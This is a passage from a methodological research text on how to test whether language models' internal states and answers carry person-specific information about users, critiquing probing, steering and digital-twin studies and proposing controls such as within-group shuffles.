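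Williams and Beer's own definition can count information as redundant even when the two sources have nothing in common. Suppose the target is a record with two unrelated 1-bit entries, a person's age group and whether she keeps bees. G reveals only the first and H only the second. The definition counts 1 bit as redundant, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. A definition that assigns no redundancy here would give each source 1 unique bit. I(H;T|G) is 1 bit under both definitions, so a study can report it without choosing between them. A study that also reports the separate parts should name its definition and check whether another one changes the result.

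## Results that look person-specific and are not

A probe can predict something about each individual quite well even when the model's internal state contains nothing about that individual. In one published study, the differences between people are in the probes. In another, the probes may have learned to tell human writing from machine writing.

### One probe per reader

Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026), in *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, used recordings of brain activity and eye movements from 30 people reading sentences. They ran the same sentences through Qwen 2.5 7B and compressed its state for each word to 50 numbers. They then trained a linear probe for each reader to predict that reader's brain activity at each word, plus one probe on all 30 readers together. On new sentences, the individual probes' predictions of high-gamma power (the strength of fast brain waves) had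 an average correlation of 0.183 with the measured values, compared with 0.020 for the pooled probe. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that language models contain stable, person-specific directions.

In one test of this result, the separate probes had almost no advantage in predicting how often a reader looked at a word, which depends mostly on the word itself (0.234 compared with 0.231). In another, scrambling which brain signal belonged to which word reduced the correlation for high-gamma power to about 0.001. The separate probes still did better after the effects of word length, frequency, position and predictability were removed (0.169 compared with 0.057). Results were similar with Llama 3.1 8B.

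Two more tests used pupil size instead of brain waves. In the first, probes had an average correlation of 0.369 with the reader they were trained on and 0.143 with other readers. In the second, probes trained on the first and second halves of a reader's session had similar weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.824. The 0.369 is probably too high, because the separate probes reached only 0.261 on new sentences. This suggests that the first test included some of their training data, though 0.261 is still well above the 0.143 for other readers.

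Readers evidently differ in how they respond to words, and these differences last for at least a session. That doesn't mean the model's states encode them. The recordings come from two datasets. All 12 participants in the first read the same sentences, according to *Advancing NLP with Cognitive Language Processing Signals* (2019). The other 18 also read identical sentences, in the same order, as Hollenstein, Troendle and colleagues (2019) report in *ZuCo 2.0*. The model received only the sentences, so its state at a given word is the same whoever was reading. The formula for the probes makes this clear:

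prediction for reader i at word w = x(w) · βᵢ + bᵢ

Here x(w) is the compressed state, βᵢ is a list of 50 weights and bᵢ is a constant. Only βᵢ and bᵢ depend on the reader. For words that everyone read, the state contains no information about who was reading.

Even word length could produce the same pattern of results. Suppose the beekeeper's brain signal rises with the length of a word and the chess coach's falls:

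| Letters in the word | Beekeeper's signal | Chess coach's signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A separate probe for each woman predicts her signal perfectly from the number of letters, while a pooled probe can only predict 2 every time. Each separate probe would be stable over time and fail on the other woman, even though the number of letters in a word contains no information about who is reading it. In the real data, separate probes also had an advantage with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector (0.057 compared with −0.006). The advantage was larger with the language model's states, probably because they describe the words in more detail.

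One control is to compare the model's states for two people given the same input. If the states are identical, any difference between the predictions for those people comes from the probes. To measure person-specific information, a study would have to give the model something each participant wrote, followed by a shared sentence, and use the same probe for everyone. If this probe predicted a participant's brain activity better when the model had read her own messages than when it had read those of another woman in her demographic group, the model's states would contain information about her.

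### Human writing or one person's writing

In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected texts that users had written, such as headlines for news articles, and had GPT-3.5 write another text from each input. They gave both sets of texts to Llama 2 7B and, for each user, trained probes on its states to separate the real texts from the generated ones. The average AUC was above 0.85 at every layer, which they interpret as evidence that the states robustly encode each user's style.

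Using the same article for both headlines controls for topic. But all the negative examples are machine-written, so a probe could reach a high AUC just by recognizing machine writing.

Other research shows that human and machine text are easy to separate. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained linear probes to do this without any information about who the human writers were. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used the state at the last token. Their probes reached an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00 in 16 settings and needed only 10 to 100 examples to come close to their best score. The probe directions were similar across datasets, which suggests that they don't depend on particular writers. *SV-Detect* (2026) uses this kind of contrast to detect AI-generated text.

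The difference may be weaker in short texts. *RepreGuard* (2025) reports that human and machine texts produce largely similar states over roughly the first 20 tokens, and many headlines are that short. But Quaremba and colleagues' probes, averaged across layers, reached 0.92 to 0.96 on social media posts.

To separate the two explanations, let dᵤ be the average difference between the states for user u's real texts and those for the generated ones, and let d be the average of dᵤ over all users. Then

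dᵤ = d + (dᵤ − d)

The first term, d, is how human writing in general differs from GPT-3.5's. Only the second term can distinguish one user from another. A high AUC for each user could come entirely from d.

Some evidence suggests that the second term matters too. For one user, the tokens that best matched the vector included a colon and parts of "Tips for", which recur in that user's headlines. Adding users' vectors to the model's states also made its output more like their real texts. In tweet paraphrasing, the overlap score ROUGE-L rose from 0.251 to 0.283. But making the output more human in general could also raise the score. Adding another user's vector instead would show how much of the improvement is specific to the user.

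A simple check is to train a probe to tell the beekeeper's real headlines from the generated ones, then test it on the chess coach's real and generated headlines. If the AUC hardly falls, the probe is mostly detecting human writing. The direct test is to train a probe to tell the beekeeper's real headlines from the chess coach's real headlines.

### Choosing the other users

Other users usually write about different topics, so a contrast that uses them as negatives can reflect the topic as well as the person. *Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a steering vector by contrasting a user's past records with other people's. It retrieves the user's records for their relevance to the current request but draws the others at random, so the vector partly reflects relevance. *FleetPilot* (2026), which presents another steering method, acknowledges that the linear approximation behind such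 methods doesn't show that a contrast isolates a user's preferences.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much the choice of other users matters. Their model sorted news articles into categories with the help of six articles from the user's history. They then replaced this history with other people's:

| History | Accuracy (%) | Loss compared with own history (points) |
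|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4 | |
| Articles from several users, matched on category and similar in text | 78.4 | 0.9 |
| A similar user's | 75.8 | 3.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2 | 10.1 |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1 | 2.3 |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered performance by 10.1 points, over four times the loss from removing the history. Most of that loss came from misleading topics, so it is weaker evidence of personalization than it looks. When the model saw only the categories of the six past articles and not their text, replacing the user's categories with a random user's reproduced 86% of the loss.

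These results are accuracies, but the same replacements would work for internal states. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) choose replacements carefully, matching each of a user's records with other users' records on the task, the context, relevance to the current request, length and, where available, date. They don't match on what the user did in response, since that would remove the personal difference they want to measure. For headlines, this means matching the articles but not the headlines.

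### Remembered, learned or inferred

A probe may distinguish one user from another using information that did not come from the current text. The model may have memorized facts about a famous person during its original training, or learned to associate an identifier with someone during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). If a person appears in neither set of training data, everything the internal state encodes about them as an individual has to come from the current text.

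One sentence in ZuCo 2.0 describes how Henry Ford left Edison Illuminating and formed the Detroit Automobile Company with other investors. A model that recognizes Ford may represent many facts about him that the sentence doesn't mention. If a probe recovered his birthplace, this would show that the model has memorized facts about Ford, but not that it can infer where people come from based on what they write.

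Invented names can separate memory from inference. A researcher takes something that a famous person wrote, and something by another person with the same group attributes, and presents each under both a famous and an invented name:

| | Famous person's text | Other person's text |
|---|---|---|
| Famous name | Memory and inference | Memory from the name |
| Invented name | Inference from the text | Neither |

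The cells show what could help a probe predict a fact about the famous person. If the probe succeeds only in the first row, the name is triggering a memory. The invented name should suggest the same gender and ethnic background as the real one, because models infer both from names. The model might also recognize a well-known text without the name, so unpublished texts are safer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of whether models can recognize AI-written text, used unpublished chat messages that students wrote for the study. The same precautions make sense for bloggers and anyone else with many public posts.

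Fine-tuning can store similar information about a person under an arbitrary identifier. *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) gives each social media user a made-up token, puts it in front of all that user's posts and trains BERT further on them. The token's vector then summarizes how the user writes. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model on each of eight authors' books. Each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by the others. Both methods capture information about individuals, but they store it in the model's weights. A new user's token would carry no such information until the model had been trained on that user's posts.

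A user's history can act as an identifier, as can a unique combination of demographic attributes. Romanova and colleagues trained some models with each user's history permanently replaced by a similar user's. Their accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as that of models trained with the users' own histories, but it fell to 76.1% when they were given the real histories. The models may have learned to recognize each user by the replacement history, although they may also have adapted to its content.

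The remedy is to test on people who were not in the training data. In another experiment by Romanova and colleagues, the advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's was 3.2 points for users seen in training but 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2) for new users. For identifiers such as POLAR's, swapping two users' tokens while leaving their posts unchanged would show how much of a result depends on the token.

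### Shuffling who wrote what

For strangers, a probe may still succeed by chance or by using group information. A within-group shuffle tests for this, as it does in conditional probing, except that the researcher now reassigns whole conversations instead of answers and keeps the number per person the same. If r of N shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, then

p = (1 + r) / (1 + N)

If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 0.001. If topic is in the control set, the shuffle should only swap conversations on the same topic.

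This test would reveal the problem with Zhang and colleagues' design even if the negatives were still machine-written. The researcher would shuffle the real headlines among users, keeping each one paired with the generated headline for the same article. Each probe would still be comparing human with machine writing. If the average AUC were 0.88 with the headlines assigned to their real users and 0.86 with them shuffled, only 0.02 would depend on who the user is.

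Shuffling would not reveal that the model's state in the brain study is the same for every reader. If a researcher shuffled the recordings among readers of the same sentence, the separate probes would probably lose their advantage, because readers respond differently. The original result would then pass the test, so checking for identical inputs is still necessary.

What a significance test shows also depends on which labels the researcher shuffles. POLAR measures whether a user's vector is closer to one list of words than to another, and its significance test shuffles the words between the lists. On a white-supremacist forum, all 2,082 users were significantly closer to racial slurs than to neutral terms. Because this result holds for every user, it doesn't distinguish one from another, and it seems to reflect a trait of the community. To test whether the users differ from each other, the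 researcher would have to shuffle posts between them.

Similar tests can check whether an effect is concentrated in a few people. In Romanova and colleagues' study, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping in a random user's history. Chance could produce almost the same concentration without a highly distinctive minority, because each user had only about five test articles. When the researchers redrew each user's results at random from everyone's, the Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has an equal share) was 0.758, compared with 0.761 in the real data. The effect varied slightly more between real users than between the redrawn ones, so some people may benefit more from their own history, but five articles each are too few to identify them.

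## Comparing internal measurements with the model's answers

People who worry about what a chatbot has learned about them will care most about information that affects its replies. Researchers can test for such information by having the model predict each person's answers to a questionnaire and checking whether the predictions distinguish people in the same demographic group. The test requires no access to internal states, so it also works with commercial models.

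Let A be the model's answer. The model computes A from its states during the conversation and from a question that is the same for everyone. If H includes the states at every layer and token, the data-processing inequality gives

I(A;P|G) ≤ I(H;P|G)

Any person-specific information in a model's answers must also be in its internal states, because the model computes its answers from those states. The states can contain information that the answers don't reveal, since models don't use everything they encode. But a gap between the two measurements can also come from how researchers question the model or train the probe that measures its states.

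### Accuracy and correlation across people

The largest set of individual-level results comes from digital twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies in which 1,784 participants from the Twin-2K-500 survey answered new questions. The 164 outcomes included attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 predicted each person's answers from their answers to over 500 earlier questions, from only their 14 demographic answers, or from no information about them.

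| What the model read | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a share of the answer scale. Using hundreds of personal answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over the level achieved with demographics, which was not significant, but it raised the correlation between predicted and actual answers by over a third.

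Peng and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate how much they feel a lack of control. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. From demographics alone, the model might predict 3 for both, so each prediction is off by one point. From the full records, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, so accuracy hasn't changed, but the model now correctly predicts who feels less in control and by how much. In the real data for this question, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

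Residual specificity concerns differences between people of the same group, so correlation suits it better. An error that is the same for everyone doesn't affect whether the model can tell people apart, and a researcher could remove it by subtracting the same amount from every prediction. Zhang and Ma made a similar correction for each question in a personality test. The correction almost eliminated the differences in average trait scores between people and their twins but hardly changed the correlations across people.

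However, a correlation across all participants still includes differences between groups, as the 0.145 for demographics alone shows. It can also include differences between versions of a question. The model reached 0.080 without any personal information because some participants saw different versions. Therefore, neither 0.197 nor the increase of 0.052 measures the residual. To measure it, researchers could either calculate the correlation among people with the same demographics who saw the same version, or use conditional probing with the group attributes and question version as the baseline and the model's prediction in place of its internal state.

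Even the full correlation of 0.197 is low, corresponding to about 4% of the variance in people's answers. Peng and colleagues tried other settings and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was 0.232. Stronger models have come out since. The participants had stated their traits and opinions in a survey, whereas a chatbot usually has to infer them from conversation.

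It also matters whether a correlation is computed across questions or across people. Zhang and Ma found medium to large correlations between a person's answers and their twin's across several questions. But most people agree more with certain statements than with others, so a twin can score well on this measure by giving the typical answer to each question. Only a correlation across people, computed one question at a time, tests whether the model predicts who differs from the rest.

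### Answers near the group's center

If models rely on demographics, their answers for a person should be close to what is typical of the person's group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions three times for each person: with no information about the person, with a demographic profile, and after a conversation about careers or investments.

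The group's center is its median answer to each question. The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to this center than the person's own answers are. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another real person from the group, and the rate was about 50%. They also measured agreement, the correlation between the model's and the person's answers across the 55 questions. In the table, agreement after a conversation is the average for the two topics.

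| Model | Rate with profile (%) | Rate after conversation (%) | Agreement with no information | Agreement with profile | Agreement after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.2 | 71.7 | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 40.0 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4 | 46.7 | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 |
| QwQ 32B | 66.9 | 52.4 | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 |
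| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.3 | 43.8 | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 19.5 | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 |

With a profile, most models' answers were closer to the group's center than people's own answers were. This happened less often after a conversation for all seven models. Zhong and colleagues think this is because the conversations provide evidence about the individual that overrides the stereotype.

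The way they produced the conversations rules out much of this explanation. GPT-5 played each user on the basis of the demographic profile. It could invent a hobby or a worry about money, but these details had no connection to the real survey participant. Two participants with the same profile could hold opposite values, and nothing in their conversations would reveal which was which. If T is a participant's real answers and X the conversation, then

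I(X;T|profile) = 0

X can't give a model more information about the participant's values than the profile contains. The agreement scores are consistent with this. Only Qwen2.5 7B had higher agreement with people when given a conversation than when given a profile, and its agreement was even higher when it was given no information.

Random errors also lower the homogenization rate. If the beekeeper's answers differ from her group's center by two points on 12 of the 55 questions, her distance from the center is √(12 × 2²), or about 6.9.

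| What the model answers | Distance from the center | Counted as closer to the center | Contains information about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's center | 0 | Yes | No |
| The center, with a random error of one point on every question | 7.4 | No | No |
| The center, moved halfway toward her own answers | 3.5 | Yes | Yes |

The random errors make the model look as if it treats her as an individual. Zhong and colleagues suggest that noise explains the low rate for Llama 3.1 8B. In the last row, the model's answers reflect exactly which questions set her apart, but the measure counts them as homogenized. Good predictions generally vary less than people do, because a model that is uncertain about someone makes smaller errors by predicting values near the average. A rate above 50% therefore doesn't prove that a model has made no use of information about the individual.

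Peng and colleagues found that predictions from the full record were on average closer to predictions from demographics alone (a distance of 0.132) than to people's real answers (0.252). They interpret this as stereotyping, but people's answers also vary by chance, which accounts for some of the larger distance.

Zhong and colleagues also tested four models on 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three models' answers were significantly farther from the group centers with these conversations than with profiles. Real conversations can contain person-specific information, but distance from the group doesn't show whether the answers moved toward the person's own views.

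### Better tests of the answers

A more direct test is to subtract the group's center from both the model's answers and the person's, then correlate the differences across people. Random errors lower this correlation, but the cautious answers in the last row of the table would still score well.

A second check is to shuffle conversations among people in the same group. If the model predicts the beekeeper's answers as well from the chess coach's conversation as from her own, its predictions contain no information specific to her that is relevant to those questions. *Necessary for What?* (2026) similarly shuffles whole demographic profiles, so that the model predicts one survey respondent's answers from another's profile.

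Preferences that contradict a stereotype are especially useful for testing what a model knows about an individual, because the model can't guess them from the person's group. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models had to infer preferences that users had revealed indirectly in earlier conversations. They were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. A benchmark made up mostly of stereotypical preferences would therefore overstate how much models know about individuals.

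### When a probe does better than the answers

Several studies report that a model's internal states reveal more about people's opinions than its answers do, but all of them concern groups rather than individuals. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, probed models for the opinions of 22 demographic groups. The probes' predictions matched the groups' real answer distributions 52–66% better than the models' outputs did. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) reports a similar gap for political preferences.

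Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined what makes up such a gap. The study compared 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as age and political party. For each pair of groups, it measured how much their answers to US opinion surveys differed, and how far apart Mistral 7B's internal states were when a prompt described one group or the other. Across 1,089 places in the model, the correlation between these two distances reached 0.63, after correction for picking the best place. Groups whose survey answers differed more thus tended to be farther apart inside the model, although the relationship was much weaker for groups defined by race and religion.

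This structure hardly affected the answers. When Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt, the predicted answers moved about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, while the total error was about 0.37. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the shift was 3.9% of the error.

A probe on a small part of the model's states still predicted each group's answers better than the model itself did. But Robbani also tested a baseline that ignores the group and predicts the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question. For groups defined by age and party, the distances from the survey results were:

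| Prediction | Distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.300 |
| Probe | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups | 0.133 |

The baseline used no information about the group, but it still beat the probe. The probe therefore seems to outperform the model because it better estimates how people in general answer each question, which it could learn from the survey data it was trained on.

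When Robbani ranked the groups on each question, the probes' rankings had correlations of −0.05 to 0.07 with the real ones. The model's answers did at least as well, at 0.06 to 0.11, though correlations above 0.8 were possible even with the survey's sampling noise. So the states seemed much more informative than the answers on one measure, but not for ranking groups on individual questions. The distances between groups can still be realistic because they combine hundreds of questions, so errors on individual questions average out.

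An individual-level version would compare people within one group rather than groups. Each person would need to answer many questions and have several conversations with the model. Researchers would check whether the model's internal states differ more between people whose answers differ more, then swap those people's conversations and measure how far the model's answers move toward the other person's. The baseline would be the average answer of the rest of the group. A single person's answers are much noisier than a group average, so retest reliability would limit the scores more than in a comparison of groups.

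### Asking a model about its user

Another approach is to ask the model what it thinks of the user. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2025) compares this with using a decoder, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about the original model's internal states.

They built the training data from what they call revealed beliefs. If a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, its answer reveals a belief that the user lives in Japan. They trained the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B on about 79,000 artificial examples in which the revealed belief matched the intended attribute.

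On real conversations from PRISM, this decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. It matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time. This makes sense if the model is sometimes wrong about the user, because the decoder is supposed to recover the model's belief rather than the user's actual gender.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder identified gender correctly 47% of the time, while direct questions reached 26% with free answers and 6% with multiple choice. Guessing at random between "male" and "female" would be right about half the time, so the decoder did no better than chance, and the large gap is weak evidence of how much the states contain. The 6% score is too far below chance to come from ignorance alone. Choi and colleagues note that gender is a more controversial attribute for a model to state, and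 that direct questions often worked well for other attributes.

To adapt the decoder to individuals, one could ask it about something like the user's sense of humor and compare its replies with real ratings from people in the same group. Like any powerful probe, the decoder might make inferences that the original model never made. Choi and colleagues address this by changing the original model's internal states until the decoder reports a different attribute, then checking whether the original model's behavior also changes. A decoder that read and wrote at all layers did much better on this test than one that read only a middle layer, although neither was clearly better at reading the states.

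The way researchers record answers can also hide information. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, when asked opinion questions 50 times for each of 100 combinations of question and persona, a model gave the same answer every time in 57 combinations. Suppose the beekeeper's conversation lowers the probability of the usual answer from 99.9% to 99%. The model would still probably give that answer all 50 times. Recording the probability of each option would reveal the change.

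Researchers should also examine how the model responds to requests that aren't about the user. Holmov and colleagues found that changing a model's internal estimate of the user's intent changed whether the model refused the same harmful request.

### Four combinations of states and answers

A fair comparison should use the internal states and the model's answers to predict the same target for the same people, with the same group attributes as a baseline. The probe learns from other people's real answers, so the method that uses the model's answers should too. A researcher can record the probability the model gives each option and train a small predictor to predict people's real answers from those probabilities.

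In the earlier hypothetical study, adding the internal state to the group attributes reduced the loss from 0.95 to 0.80 bits per answer. If adding the model's answer probabilities instead reduced it only to 0.92, simple predictors could extract five times as much information beyond the group attributes from the states as from the answer probabilities.

Each measurement may or may not find person-specific information, which gives four possible results:

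| Found in the states | Found in the answers | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The information reaches the output | Whether changing the states changes the answers |
| Yes | No | The model doesn't use the information here, or the questions don't bring it out | Answer probabilities, other questions and other behavior |
| No | Yes | The probe missed something, or the answer test has a flaw | Other layers and tokens, and a within-group shuffle |
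| No | No | The conversation lacks the information, or neither method can extract it | Whether a strong reader can find it in the text |

Even when both measurements find information about a person, it may not be the same information. The states might encode the beekeeper's hobby while the answers reflect her blunt style. To test this, researchers can insert states from her conversation while the model processes the chess coach's, and see whether the answers move toward the beekeeper's real ones. Robbani did this for groups. For groups defined by race and political ideology, replacing the states at one layer produced 42% of the effect of replacing the whole identity in the prompt. This was the only clear result among the six kinds of group, and the internal distances for these groups were among the least realistic. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing parts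 of the attention step one at a time to find those through which a user's profile affects the output.

If the information appears in the model's internal states but not in its answers, a useful check is to state the relevant facts in the prompt and see whether the model can use them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave models people's personality profiles and had the models fill in the questionnaire as those people. Only GPT-4 used the profiles convincingly. A model that can't answer correctly from an explicit description may also fail to use what it has inferred from a conversation, so its answers would be a poor guide to what its states encode.

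Information that appears only in the answers contradicts the inequality, unless the probe covered only part of the states. A probe on the last token of the conversation can easily miss information this way. If the beekeeper mentioned her hives at the start and a question about honey follows, the model's attention can retrieve that fact from the earlier tokens. Probing the states after the question, or at every token, would probably find the missing information. If it doesn't, the answers may only seem person-specific because the control set left out a group attribute.

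When neither measurement finds anything, interpreting the result requires the ceiling estimated from the text. If a strong reader can predict the beekeeper's opinion of a joke from her conversation, the text contained the information, and the model under study either failed to infer it or encoded it in a form the probe couldn't detect.
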